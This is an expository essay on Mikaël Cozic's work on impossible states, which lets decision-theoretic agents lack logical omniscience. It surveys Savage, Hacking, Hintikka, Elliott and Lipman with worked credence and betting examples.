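# Cozic's Impossible States: Rational Choice without Logical Omniscience

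## Why standard decision theory assumes perfect logicians

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose, or ought to choose, when they cannot be sure what their choices will bring about. In its standard form, an agent assigns a probability to each way the world might be and a value to each outcome, according to how much it wants that outcome. It then chooses the option whose outcomes have the highest average value, weighted by probability. An agent who fits this framework never makes a mistake in logic and never has a logical question left to work out. Philosophers call this logical omniscience, the assumption that an agent believes every logical truth and every logical consequence of what it believes.

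In *Impossible States at Work* (2006), the French philosopher Mikaël Cozic tries to do without the assumption that agents are perfect logicians. He lets them assign probability both to ordinary states and to "impossible states", in which words such as "not" and "and" don't follow their usual rules. A few definitions will show how the standard theory comes to assume logical omniscience, and so why impossible states might be useful.

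### States, credences and acts

A state is a way things could be, specified in every respect that matters to the choice. For someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, two states, "rain" and "dry", may be enough. If it also matters whether it is windy or calm, there are four. In a possible state, "not", "and" and "or" follow classical logic. "Not A" is true exactly when A is not true, "A and B" is true exactly when both A and B are true, and "A or B" is true exactly when at least one of them is true.

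A proposition is a set of states. The proposition that it rains is the set of all states in which it rains. If states specify only whether it rains and whether it is windy, this set has two members, rain with wind and rain without wind.

Credence is degree of belief, measured from 0 to 1. The agent divides a total credence of 1 among the states, and its credence in a proposition is the sum of its credences in the states where the proposition is true. If it gives 0.1 to windy rain and 0.3 to still rain, its credence in rain is 0.4.

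An act, in the decision theory that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954, is a function that gives a consequence for each state. Taking the bus is the act that gives a dry ride if it rains and a slightly dull one if it does not. Its expected utility is the sum, over states, of the probability of the state times the utility of the consequence there. Weatherson (2024), in *Knowledge*, has a small example about a man called Ragnar on his way to work, with a probability of rain of 0.4:

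| | Rain (0.4) | Dry (0.6) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Bus | 3 | 4 | 3.6 |

Ragnar should take the bus, although walking would be better on a dry day and a dry day is more likely.

Savage's representation theorem shows that an agent whose preferences among acts meet certain conditions chooses as if it maximised expected utility with some probabilities and utilities. Savage therefore did not need to suppose that people carry such numbers in their heads. *On rereading Savage* (2021) traces the result to Frank Ramsey's and Bruno de Finetti's account of probability as a betting rate, and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem on utility. Although the theory deals only in patterns of preference, it still makes demands on people's reasoning, because the acts are functions on states and the states already obey logic.

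### How omniscience follows

Logical omniscience follows from these definitions in a few lines, without a separate postulate. Here [A] is the set of states in which the sentence A is true, and C(A) is the agent's credence in A, the sum of the probabilities of the states in [A].

If A is a logical truth, it holds in every possible state, so [A] is the whole set and C(A) = 1. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, uses the example of a first-year student who has just learned truth tables and meets Peirce's Law, "if (if (if p then q) then p) then p". The logician's "if" used here is false only when its first part is true and its second false. Let p be "it rains" and q "it is windy". In the two states with rain, the final p is true, so the whole sentence is true. In the two dry states, "if p then q" is true because p is false. That makes "if (if p then q) then p" false,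 so the whole sentence is true because its first part is false. The sentence therefore holds in all four states, and whatever probabilities the student assigns to them add up to 1. The model thus makes the student certain of Peirce's Law even before working through the truth table. Pettigrew comments that a student who is less than certain at the start, and grows more confident with each completed row, is surely not irrational.

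Logically equivalent sentences are true in the same states, so if A and B are equivalent, [A] = [B], the two sums have the same terms, and C(A) = C(B). Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, gives the mathematical example of the Axiom of Choice, the Well-Ordering Theorem and Zorn's lemma, which are equivalent given the other usual axioms of set theory. He asks whether it was irrational to give them different credences before anyone had proved the equivalence, and it is hard to see why it would have been.

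Suppose B is a consequence of A. Then every state in [A] is also in [B], and C(B) is C(A) plus the probability of any states where B holds without A. That probability cannot be negative, so C(B) is at least C(A). Dogramaci gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem. Under this rule, nobody could ever have been less confident in the theorem than in the axioms of arithmetic. But the first proof that Andrew Wiles presented in public contained an error, so a little doubt at the time seems reasonable.

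The mathematical examples need slightly stronger assumptions than the student's. If only "not", "and" and "or" follow their usual logical rules in every state, Fermat's theorem could still be true in some states and false in others. To make it true in all of them, one must also require that "every" and "some" follow their usual rules and that the axioms of arithmetic hold. Decision theorists normally take this for granted because they think of states as ways the world could really be, and arithmetic is the same in all of those.

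The same derivation works for all-or-nothing belief, where it is much better known. In epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief, an agent knows a sentence when it is true in all the worlds the agent considers possible, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* explains. ("World" and "state" are interchangeable here.) If those worlds all obey logic, the agent knows every logical truth and everything that follows from what it knows. Credences are slightly less demanding when an argument has several premises. Someone who believes A and believes B must, on the all-or-nothing model, believe "A and B", while someone with credence 0.9 in each may have a credence as low as 0.8 in the conjunction. But the lower credence comes from uncertainty about the premises, and the model still leaves no room for doubt about whether the argument is valid.

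### A bet on a digit of π

Savage himself illustrated the difficulty in 1967 with a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π. To comply with the theory, this person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking, or whether trying to include it would lead to paradox. The philosopher Hacking replied the same year, in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*, that the problem concerns logical consequence as a whole.

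An example with invented numbers shows the problem. Suppose naming the right digit pays 10 euros and computing it costs 20. A person with no idea gives credence 1/10 to each candidate, so she expects 1 euro from a guess. She would lose 10 euros by computing the digit first, so she should guess. The standard model can't represent her uncertainty. If the digit is in fact 7, it is 7 in every possible state, so her credence in 7 must be 1, a bet on 7 is worth 10 euros to her, and a bet on 4 is worth nothing. If she guesses 4, she violates the theory, even though finding the right digit would have cost her more than the prize.

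Changing her probabilities would not help, because the bet on 7 pays 10 euros in every possible state. Savage defines an act as a function from states to outcomes, so the bet is the same act as a gift of 10 euros. The theory therefore cannot represent her preference for the gift.

The opposite kind of absurdity arises when information is easy to get. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) imagine that Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless John Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon. It is seconds before noon, and Moriarty has left the answer on a note within easy reach. Watson may obviously look, but if he satisfies the probability axioms, he is already certain of the solution. Looking would then take a little effort and gain him nothing, so the rule of maximising expected utility forbids it.

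Despite all this, the assumption remains in economics. In *Getting the Picture*, Akerlof, Holden and Li (2026) describe standard theory as one in which people immediately derive all the consequences of their information. They contrast this with someone deciding whether to refinance a mortgage, who may know every relevant fact and not see what follows from them.

### Why theorists keep the assumption, and what Hacking answered

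Standard decision theory assumes perfect logicians partly for convenience. Pettigrew points out that probability was first applied to belief in cases such as estimating a coin's bias from twenty tosses, where anyone who understands the set-up can see how the hypotheses and the evidence bear on each other. Assuming logical omniscience does no harm in such cases.

The best-known argument for assuming perfect logicians is the Dutch book argument of Ramsey and de Finetti. Someone with credence 0.6 in a sentence should regard 60 cents as the fair price of a bet that pays 1 euro if the sentence is true, so she should be glad to sell that bet for 70 cents. If the sentence is Peirce's Law, a logical truth, she collects 70 cents and pays out 1 euro in every possible state, for a certain loss of 30 cents. A more recent argument, by the philosopher James Joyce, uses accuracy instead of money. For any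 credences that break the probability axioms, there are others that are closer to the truth in every possible world.

Both arguments depend on the phrase "every possible". Hacking noticed this about the first, and most later work on the problem, including Cozic's, builds on his observation. The seller of the bet loses in every logically possible state. But she has not finished her truth table, so as far as she can tell there may be a state in which the sentence is false and she keeps the 70 cents. Hacking proposed to judge her by what is possible for her. On Pettigrew's account of this "personal possibility", a state counts as possible until the person has ruled it out by looking, remembering or working through a proof. By this standard, selling the bet would be irrational if she lost in every state she had not ruled out, but not if only a better logician could detect the sure loss.

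Dogramaci reports the proposal in terms of the axioms. A person must give credence 1 to a logical truth when she knows that it is one. When she knows that A and B exclude each other, she must also obey additivity, the rule that her credence in "A or B" is the sum of her credences in A and in B.

Many defenders of omniscience would grant all this about students and gamblers and say that the theory describes an ideal. Dogramaci answers defenders whose ideal is a person who obeys every norm of rationality. He sees no reason why such a person should have unlimited speed or memory. He thinks that an instruction to calculate faster or work through more proofs belongs to the theory of the perfect calculator and is not a norm of rationality. One can find the ideal unhelpful for decision theory without settling that dispute. Even if a perfect Watson would know the answer, the actual Watson has only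 a few seconds to decide whether to look at the note. Elga and Rayo observe that looking is in some sense the smart thing to do, and a theory of choice should be able to capture that sense.

### Hintikka's impossible worlds

Epistemic logicians reached a similar idea while working on all-or-nothing belief. Jaakko Hintikka, who had introduced the possible-worlds treatment of knowledge in 1962, at first defended its consequences. He argued that anyone who denies knowing what follows from her own knowledge holds an indefensible position, because an argument she would accept could persuade her to abandon it. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, finds this defence inadequate. Some sentences are too long for anyone to parse, let alone accept. If the defence requires only that a proof exist, it merely restates that the consequences of her knowledge follow from it.

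By 1975 Hintikka had changed his mind. In Hintikka's *Impossible possible worlds vindicated*, first published that year, he grants that the assumption of omniscience is "obviously mistaken". Jago sets out the problem as Hintikka then saw it, as four claims that cannot all be true:

1. A person knows A exactly when A is true in every world that is possible as far as she knows.
2. Sometimes a person knows A and does not know B, although B follows logically from A.
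3. A sentence is logically true exactly when it is true in every possible world.
4. Every world that is possible as far as somebody knows is logically possible.

Hintikka gave up the fourth. He wrote that people who have not worked out all the consequences of what they know may have to reckon with "options which only look possible but which contain hidden contradictions".

Hintikka also described what such a world might be like. The things in a world are like balls in an urn, and a sentence with nested quantifiers ("for everyone there is someone who...") is like an instruction to draw several balls in a row. In a classical world the contents stay the same from draw to draw. Hintikka added worlds in which the contents change, but too late to affect sentences that call for only a few draws. The construction is ingenious but solves only part of the problem. "Not", "and" and "or" still work normally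 in these worlds, so Peirce's Law is true in all of them, and they cannot represent the uncertainty of the student with the unfinished truth table.

### Cozic's starting point and aims

By the early 2000s, impossible worlds were a familiar device for modelling belief, and Hacking had loosened the rules for credence. In the abstract of *Impossible States at Work*, Cozic calls logical omniscience a "never-ending problem" in epistemic logic. He adds that people seldom notice the same problem in models of partial belief, and that models of choice inherit it from whichever model of belief they rest on. "Seldom" is fair, because although Savage and Hacking raised the probabilistic version in 1967 and a few others took it up later, Elga and Rayo remarked in 2021 that much of the literature was still about all-or-nothing belief, and they referred readers to Cozic for the connection between the two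 versions. The abstract does not explain how the inheritance works, but the π bet suggests an answer. Omniscience affects choice through the probabilities, because the agent must be certain that the digit is 7, and through the acts, because the model treats the bet and the gift as the same act.

Cozic credits his remedy to Hacking and the economist Barton Lipman, who brought impossible states into the theory of preference in 1999. In his 2007 tutorial, *Models of Beliefs for Boundedly Rational Agents*, he names Hintikka as the pioneer of the approach and calls his own contribution "a sort of plea for impossible states". Cozic's states depart further from logic than Hintikka's urns do, and the student needs states of this kind. *Probabilistic Unawareness* (2016), also by Cozic, describes them as subjective states in which the logical connectives "can have a non-classical behavior".

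The same article distinguishes omniscience from a second idealisation, full awareness. Pierre, who is renting a holiday house, may be unsure whether there is an airport nearby, or he may never have considered the question. The impossible states in the 2006 paper model people who are aware of a question but have not worked out the answer.

The chapter is on pages 47 to 68 of *Cognitive Economics: New Trends* (2006), edited by Richard Topol and Bernard Walliser. The publisher's description defines cognitive economics, in its narrower sense, as the study of the mental and adaptation processes of economic agents, so a paper on people who cannot compute everything belongs there. Cozic had been working on the subject for some time. His list of publications includes talks under the chapter's title in Amsterdam in 2005 and Málaga in 2006, and a 466-page work from 2005 on the cognitive foundations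 of choice under bounded rationality.

In the abstract, Cozic sets himself two tasks. The logical task is to extend the impossible-state models from full belief to probability and give a completeness theorem for them, a proof that his axioms and rules derive every formula that is true in all such models. The other is to replace the idealised models of belief in theories of choice with the weakened ones, and to discuss the questions that this "unidealization" raises.

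## Probability over possible and impossible states

The logical half of Cozic's project needs a model in which a person can give some credence to a state where logic fails. The version below is a reconstruction based on the abstract of *Impossible States at Work*, Cozic's 2016 article, and the impossible-worlds structures in Halpern and Pucella's *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* (2007), which concern all-or-nothing knowledge.

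The modeller starts with the possible states. Each one settles whether the basic sentences p and q are true, and truth tables settle everything built from them. The modeller then adds some impossible states, where truth tables play no role. For each of these, the modeller lists the sentences that are true there, and any sentence missing from the list is not true in that state. The list may contain p and q but leave out "p and q", it may contain both p and not-p, or it may be empty. The modeller then divides a total probability of 1 among all the states, possible and impossible. Credence in a sentence is still the sum of the probabilities of the states where it is true, now including the impossible ones.

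A sentence still counts as valid when it is true in every possible state, a convention Halpern and Pucella adopt explicitly. If impossible states counted too, a single state where no sentence is true would leave no valid sentences. Under this convention, the modeller can use classical logic to reason about an agent who doesn't. Peirce's Law, for example, can be valid even though the agent doubts it.

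### A student who doubts Peirce's Law

Let T be Peirce's Law, ((p→q)→p)→p. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the student with the unfinished truth table assigns a total probability of 0.7 to the possible states and divides the remaining 0.3 between two impossible states, u1 and u2. She gives "p or not-p" probability 1, because it is true in every state she considers.

| | Probability | T | not-T | p or not-p |
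|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible states | 0.7 | true | false | true |
| u1 | 0.2 | false | true | true |
| u2 | 0.1 | false | false | true |
| Her credence | | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1 |

Every form of omniscience from the standard model now fails. T is a logical truth, but her credence in it is 0.7. T and "p or not-p" are logically equivalent, since both are true in all possible states, but she gives them different credences. T also follows from "p or not-p" (a logical truth follows from anything), yet she is less confident of the conclusion than of the premise.

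Additivity also fails, though only for sentences. Suppose she accepts "T or not-T" in every state because she recognises its form. Her credence in it is then 1, while her credences in T and in not-T add up to 0.9. The probabilities of the states themselves still add up to 1 (0.7 + 0.2 + 0.1). Additivity fails for sentences because "T or not-T" is true in u2 although neither T nor not-T is, so the set of states where it is true is no longer the union of the sets where T is true and where not-T is true.

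The two impossible states affect her credences differently. If she moved u2's probability to u1, her credences in T and not-T would be 0.7 and 0.3. She would still doubt a logical truth, but the two credences would add up to 1. Elliott (2017), in *Impossible worlds and partial belief*, points out that the sum can fall below 1 only if some state makes neither sentence true. Otherwise each state's probability counts towards at least one of the two credences. States that make both sentences true raise the sum above 1.

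State u1 is easy to interpret, since the student may think that one of the rows she hasn't reached will come out false. State u2 is harder to interpret. By Hacking's standard she should give it zero probability, because anyone who understands "not" knows that exactly one of T and not-T is true. The model therefore allows for people who reason worse than Hacking thought reasonable.

### The language and the axioms

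To prove a completeness theorem, Cozic needs a formal language that can express claims about credence. His 2016 article, *Probabilistic Unawareness*, uses one that the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced in 1999. The article also describes the 2006 chapter as dealing with omniscience in probabilistic logic, so Aumann's language is the natural choice for reconstructing the chapter. Besides "not" and "and", it has an operator for each rational number a from 0 to 1, written here as L(a, A), which means that the agent believes A to degree at least a. The operator can apply to sentences that already contain it, so the language covers beliefs about one's own beliefs. In Aumann's models, each state has its own probability measure, and L(a, A) is true in a state when that state's measure gives the set [A] a probability of at least a.

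Aviad Heifetz and Philippe Mongin found axioms for these models in 2001. Their system, which Cozic calls HM, adds the following principles to ordinary propositional logic. The last column applies them to the student.

| Principle | What it requires | The student |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Every credence is at least 0 | Holds |
| L2 | Credence in a trivial truth is 1 | Holds for "p or not-p" |
| L3 | Credences in A and not-A add up to at most 1 | Holds for T (0.9) |
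| L4 | Credences in A and not-A add up to at least 1 | Fails for T (0.9) |
| RE | Equivalent sentences get equal credence | Fails (0.7 and 1) |
| B | A counting rule for several sentences | Fails |

In its original form, L4 requires that if an agent does not believe A at least to degree a, then she believes A at most to degree a. In HM, "believes A at most to degree a" is an abbreviation for "believes not-A at least to degree 1 − a". L4 can therefore fail when there are impossible states, because an upper limit on the credence in A no longer gives a lower limit on the credence in not-A. For example, the student does not believe T at least to degree 0.75, so L4 requires her to believe not-T at least to degree 0.25, but her credence in not-T is only 0.2.

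Rule B applies to any two lists of sentences that contain the same number of truths in every possible state. For example, the number of truths among A and B in such a state equals the number among "A or B" and "A and B". So if the credences in A and B are at least 0.6 and 0.7, and the credence in "A and B" is at most 0.4, then the credence in "A or B" must be at least 0.6 + 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.9. When each list has one sentence, the rule requires equal credence in equivalent sentences, so it fails for the student, as RE does. Heifetz and Mongin need the rule to show that a consistent set of claims about credence always fits some probability measure.

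### What the completeness theorem can prove

Cozic says in his abstract that he gives an axiom system complete for "nonstandard probabilistic structures", but the abstract does not list the axioms. If the impossible states are as unconstrained as in the model above, very few axioms can hold. A reconstructed system needs ordinary propositional logic, the axiom L(0, A) for every sentence A, and the axiom that L(a, A) implies L(b, A) whenever b is smaller than a. Cozic's list may well be longer, for instance if he requires a trivial truth to hold in the impossible states too.

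The proof for the reconstructed system is short. It starts with any formula that the axioms do not refute. The formula contains finitely many claims about credence, and the axioms guarantee that these are consistent. For each sentence, there is a highest degree to which the agent believes it, and the formula never denies a lower one. The proof uses that highest degree as the agent's credence. The remaining step is to find states that yield all the chosen credences at once.

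Elliott's recipe is to order the sentences by credence and use impossible states whose lists of true sentences shrink one sentence at a time. For the student's three sentences, it assigns 0.2 to a state where all three are true, 0.5 to one where only T and "p or not-p" are true, and 0.3 to one where only "p or not-p" is true. The sums are 0.7 for T, 0.2 for not-T and 1 for "p or not-p", as before. This method can produce any finite set of credences, so every formula that the axioms do not refute is true in some model. So if a formula is true in all models, its negation is true in none, and the axioms prove the formula.

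The recipe reproduces the student's credences exactly, but with different states, including one where T and not-T are both true. Her credences therefore don't determine which states she has in mind. Because the axioms allow any credences, the logic doesn't constrain how her credence in one sentence relates to her credence in another. HM has a much harder completeness proof because it rules out far more.

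Both theorems are "weak" in the technical sense that they cover single formulas but not infinite sets of premises. Cozic explains why one cannot expect more from HM. If an agent believes A at least to degree 1/2 − 1/n for every whole number n ≥ 2, it must believe A at least to degree 1/2. But any finite set of these premises is consistent with a credence slightly below 1/2, so no finite proof can reach the conclusion. The same example works with impossible states.

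### Do other remedies do the same job?

If impossible states allow any credences whatever, a simpler device might work as well. Halpern and Pucella compare impossible worlds with three alternatives for modelling all-or-nothing knowledge. The syntactic approach lists the sentences the agent knows. In the awareness approach, the agent knows a sentence if it is true in all the worlds she considers possible and it is on a separate list of sentences she is aware of. In the algorithmic approach, she knows a sentence if a procedure she can run returns "Yes" for it.

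Earlier work had shown that the four approaches are equally expressive. For any finite list of sentences, even one containing both p and not-p, each approach has a model where the agent knows exactly the sentences on the list. With impossible worlds, a single world where exactly those sentences are true is enough. In the awareness approach, the agent considers no world possible, so every sentence is trivially true in all the worlds she considers, and her awareness list then limits her knowledge to the required sentences.

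Halpern and Pucella show that the awareness and impossible-worlds approaches are no longer equivalent when the agent has to consider some world possible. In the awareness approach, that world is an ordinary one where everything she knows is true, so she cannot know both p and not-p. In the impossible-worlds approach, she can know both if she considers only an impossible world possible. Requiring her to consider at least one ordinary world possible rules out this contradictory knowledge, but the two approaches still obey different laws about what she knows of her own knowledge.

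"Impossible States" notes that this matters especially once probability is involved. Probabilities must add up to 1, so the approach that uses no worlds is unavailable. If all the probability goes to ordinary worlds, T gets probability 1, because T is true in all of them. An awareness list can then determine whether the student has any credence in T, but it cannot lower that credence to 0.7. Impossible states can, and so could a bare list of sentences with numbers attached, although such a list doesn't explain where the numbers come from.

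### Cozic's second use of impossible states

In *Probabilistic Unawareness*, Cozic uses impossible states to model the Pierre who has never thought about airports. Three facts matter to his choice of a holiday house: whether it is within a kilometre of the sea, of a bar and of an airport. An observer therefore distinguishes eight states, but Pierre distinguishes only four because states that differ only about the airport are the same to him. In his state "near the sea and near a bar", neither "near an airport" nor its negation is true. This is the same kind of gap as in u2, but here it affects all and only the sentences that mention the airport.

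Each of the observer's states corresponds to one of these coarser states, and Pierre assigns his probabilities to the coarser states. He is aware of a sentence when it is either true or false in the coarser state. To believe a sentence to any degree, even 0, he must be aware of it. In HM, L(0, A) is an axiom, so it holds for every sentence A. In the new system, it holds exactly when Pierre is aware of A, so a credence of 0 is distinct from having no credence.

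The economists Salvatore Modica and Aldo Rustichini had defined unawareness through belief: someone is unaware of A if he doesn't believe A and doesn't believe that he doesn't believe it. Cozic gives a counterexample. Suppose someone considers two states possible. In one, A is true and he believes it, and in the other, A is false and he believes not-A. He doesn't currently believe A. He also doesn't believe that he doesn't believe it, because he does believe A in the first state. By the definition, he is unaware of A, even though he is convinced that he has an opinion about it. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) adds that if believing something entails believing that one knows it, the definition rules out being aware of a claim and falsely believing it.

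Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini proved in 1998 that, under a few natural principles about unawareness, an agent that believes every logical truth must be aware of everything. Under the same principles, an agent that believes all the consequences of its beliefs has no beliefs at all if it is unaware of anything. Pierre is unaware of airports and still has beliefs, so a model of him that keeps these principles has to weaken both halves of logical omniscience.

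Cozic weakens it only as far as Pierre's case requires. His system HMU keeps equal credence for equivalent sentences that contain the same basic sentences. Pierre may believe p to degree 1/2 and have no credence in the equivalent "(p and q) or (p and not-q)" if he is unaware of q. The link between his credences in a sentence and its negation still holds for sentences he is aware of. The main theorem is that HMU proves exactly the formulas that are true in every ordinary state of every model of this kind. To prove it, Cozic fixes a formula and discards every basic sentence, degree of belief and level of nesting not needed for that formula, which leaves finitely many states. He notes that an unpublished paper by the economist Tomasz Sadzik contained a similar result. Sadzik's *Knowledge, Awareness and Probabilistic Beliefs* appeared in 2021.

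This second model cannot represent the student's uncertainty about T. She is aware of rain and wind, so she is aware of T. By HMU's version of L2, she must then be certain of "T or not-T". That sentence is equivalent to T and contains the same basic sentences, so she must also be certain of T. Representing her uncertainty requires the freer impossible states of the 2006 project.

### Elliott's objection

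Elliott, who cites Cozic's chapter as an example of the strategy, doubts that impossible states are compatible with probability. The student gives a total probability of 0.3 to u1 and u2, the states where T is not true. The natural way to describe that set is "not-T", but her credence in not-T is only 0.2, because not-T is false in u2, so it is unclear what she believes to degree 0.3.

Probability theory normally assigns numbers to a family of sets that is closed under complements, intersections and unions, so if it contains the set of states where A is true, it also contains the set where A is not true. Suppose that for any list of sentences, there is a state where exactly those sentences are true. Then for any sentence T, no sentence is true in exactly the states where T is not, because every sentence is true together with T in some state. The agent therefore has credences in at least as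 many inexpressible propositions as expressible ones. Elliott doesn't object to occasional inexpressible thoughts. But if the set of states where "Roses are red" is not true doesn't represent the belief that roses are not red, he can't see what belief it would represent.

One might remove the gap by requiring a sentence for every complement and every intersection. Elliott shows that logic then returns. He assumes only that any three sentences that are consistent together are all true in some state where nothing flatly contradicts them. The sentence for the complement of A must then be logically equivalent to not-A, and the only sensible choice is not-A itself. The same argument applies to "A and B". So "not" and "and" behave classically in every state. In Aumann's language these are the only logical connectives, and Peirce's Law is an abbreviation for a sentence built from them. The student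 would be certain of it again. (In a language where "if" is a separate connective, it could still misbehave.)

A defender of Cozic can reply that no sentence of the formal language refers to the awkward sets. L(a, A) applies only to sentences, so the 0.3 is part of the calculation and not one of the student's beliefs. Elliott answers that the probabilities then become a complicated way of listing her credences one by one. This complaint is fair when the impossible states are unrestricted, as the recipe for matching any credences shows, but weaker when the modeller restricts them. If every state makes exactly one of T and not-T true, the student's credence in one fixes her credence in the other, so the probabilities do more than list her credences. But good restrictions are hard to find, as Bjerring argues in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*.

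Insisting that the sets do express something, such as "the sentence T is not true", is less promising. If that sentence belongs to the agent's language, some impossible states will assign it the wrong truth value too. Elliott makes this point about sentences that name the states one by one. He would rather keep the standard model and argue that people are more coherent than they seem, but it is hard to see how that would help with a student who still has two rows of a truth table to fill in.

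The reply that the awkward sets are only part of the calculation creates a problem for decision theory, because many representation theorems rely on the sets that the defender wants to ignore. In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, for example, the agent ranks propositions by preference, and Elliott observes that almost all of the theory's axioms become meaningless or trivial if no proposition the agent can think of is contained in another. An account of how the student should bet on T therefore can't simply adopt Jeffrey's theorem.

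## Choosing when some states are impossible

Once the student has probabilities for her states, she can choose without a representation theorem. She can calculate each act's expected utility as before, including u1 and u2 in the sum alongside the possible states. Cozic's abstract for *Impossible States at Work* does not list the questions this raises, so the account of choice below is again a reconstruction.

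Cozic almost certainly had to ask what an act yields in an impossible state. For Savage, a ticket that pays 100 euros if T and a plain gift of 100 euros are the same act, as are the π bet and the gift of 10 euros. Adding the impossible states u1 and u2 allows the ticket and the gift to differ, but Savage's function covers only the possible states and doesn't determine how they differ, so the modeller has to work that out from the wording of the ticket.

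### What a ticket pays where logic fails

The simplest rule is to consult the state's list of true sentences. If T is on the list, the ticket pays 100, and otherwise it pays nothing. With utility equal to money, the student's probabilities give these values:

| | Probability | Gift of 100 | Ticket on T | Ticket on not-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible states | 0.7 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| u1 | 0.2 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
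| u2 | 0.1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected utility | | 100 | 70 | 20 |

If someone offers her either the ticket on T or a sure 80 euros, she takes the 80. The ticket was bound to pay 100, so her choice costs her 20.

The rule is sensitive to wording. Suppose the ticket reads "100 euros unless not-T". In u2, not-T is not true, so this version pays 100 there and the ticket's value rises from 70 to 80, although the two wordings are logically equivalent. Elga and Rayo raise the general problem for any decision theory that allows incoherent credences. A pianist who plays a key with the ring finger of her left hand uses the second finger from the left, which is also the fourth from the right. If she can value the two descriptions differently, the theory needs a rule for choosing between them. Evidence raises the same problem, because learning "sunny and windy" might change her credences differently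 from learning "windy and sunny". A ticket can be valued by its printed words, but most acts have no printed words. Asking what the ticket would pay if T were false doesn't help either, because the question relies on a counterpossible, a conditional whose "if" clause is impossible.

Some of this also arises without impossible states. Savage's theorem requires preferences over every act, meaning every function from states to consequences. Schipper (2016), in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, argues that one can always describe states so that each specifies the consequence of every action. Some acts then assign a state a consequence that contradicts the state's description. Schipper discusses three ways of handling these incoherent acts and finds that each limits what choice experiments can reveal about beliefs.

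### Selling both tickets

The student values the ticket on T at 70 and the ticket on not-T at 20, so she will sell the first for 71 and the second for 21, collecting 92 in total. T is a logical truth, so she must pay 100 on the first ticket and is certain to lose 8. She nevertheless expects a profit. In the possible states and in u1, exactly one ticket wins and she loses 8, but in u2 neither wins and she keeps the 92. Her expected gain is 0.9 × (−8) + 0.1 × 92 = 2.

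If she had sold only the ticket on T, she would have lost 29. She owed nothing on the other ticket, so selling it reduced her loss to 8. But the smaller loss is more embarrassing, because she could have foreseen it just by knowing that exactly one of T and not-T is true, without finishing her truth table as she would have had to do to foresee the loss of 29.

On Hacking's approach, a sure loss shows irrationality only if the person loses in every state she has not yet ruled out. Pettigrew makes this precise with a theorem of de Finetti's. Each state gives T and not-T a pair of values, with 1 for true and 0 for not true. The pair is (1, 0) in the possible states, (0, 1) in u1 and (0, 0) in u2. By the theorem, some set of bets that she would accept loses money in all of these states exactly when her credences are not a weighted average of the pairs. Her credences, (0.7, 0.2), are such an average,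 with weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Without u2, the two numbers in every average add up to 1, so her credences, which add up to 0.9, are not an average of the remaining pairs. Selling both tickets is therefore irrational if she has ruled out u2, which she has done if she understands "not" and has noticed that one sentence is the negation of the other.

Pettigrew imagines someone with credences in A, B and C who has not noticed that C is the sentence "A or B". All eight combinations of truth values are open to her, so no assignment of credences is irrational. Noticing the form of C eliminates four combinations. Her credence in C must then be at least as high as her credence in A and in B, and no higher than their sum. If she also learns that A and B exclude each other, this eliminates one more combination, and her credence in C must equal that sum, as additivity requires.

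The student can learn in the same way. When she rules out u2, Pettigrew's rule rescales the remaining weights, giving her credences of about 0.78 in T and 0.22 in not-T. She will then want at least 100 for the two tickets together. This isn't ordinary conditioning on a sentence, because she may not have considered any sentence that is true in exactly the remaining states, and even "T or not-T" is also true in u2.

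Dogramaci worries that a standard this personal forbids nothing, since any sentence might be open to doubt for somebody. Pettigrew replies that the standard can still constrain each person. He has proved the law of contraposition many times, so it would be irrational for him to doubt it, though perhaps not for a beginner. A related objection is that a person could rule out every state where a sentence is false without realising it. Pettigrew denies that this can happen. But a student could work out the four rows of her truth table on separate sheets and not notice that together they complete it. Pettigrew would presumably answer that she has not finished ruling anything out, but that answer makes noticing what one has shown part of "ruling out".

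Hacking's approach might also seem too lenient, since people can avoid irrationality by never working anything out. Pettigrew, following Hacking, answers with a theorem of the statistician I. J. Good on the value of information. Suppose the student, with her original credence of 0.7 in T, can finish the table before choosing between the ticket and the sure 80. If T turns out true, she will take the ticket and get 100, and otherwise she will take the 80. She expects 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 80 = 94, which is 14 more than she gets by choosing now. If the effort of filling in two more rows is worth less than 14 euros to her, she ought to fill them in, and one can fairly criticise her if she doesn't. By the same argument, an agent who can reason without effort ought to be logically omniscient. She need not know every empirical fact, because looking things up still takes effort.

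### Lipman's theorem

So far the modeller has given the student her impossible states. Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, instead derives the states from choices. He sees serious problems with adding impossible states directly to Savage's theory. Imagine a person who can bet on the first 10,000 digits of √2 and thinks that any of them could be anything. By Lipman's count, she needs at least 100,000 states, although logic allows only one, and Savage's theory would then require her to have preferences over every function on those states. It is odd to require so much more of someone because she reasons less well. It is also unclear which impossible states to add. Finally, Savage's axioms concern preferences conditional on events, and some of these would now be nonsensical, such as envelope a holding 10 dollars more than b, b 10 more than c, and c 10 more than a.

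Lipman therefore leaves the acts as they are. He starts with a set of pieces of information, which can be thought of as sentences, and specifies which collections of them are consistent. A possible state is a consistent collection that cannot be enlarged without contradiction, and he assumes there are finitely many. Acts are functions from these possible states to real numbers. Savage uses a single preference ordering, but Lipman uses one for each consistent collection I, describing how the agent would rank the acts after learning I and doing whatever thinking the agent actually does.

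The agent "recognises" that two collections are equivalent if they are logically equivalent and lead to the same preferences. A collection I is at least as informative for the agent as J if the agent recognises I as equivalent either to J or to I and J together. Lipman's two main conditions are:

- **Representability.** After learning any given collection, the agent ranks acts in a way that a numerical scale can represent. (He exempts collections after which the agent is indifferent between all acts.)
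- **Consistency.** "At least as informative as" is transitive, and I is at least as informative as J exactly when it is at least as informative as each sentence in J taken singly.

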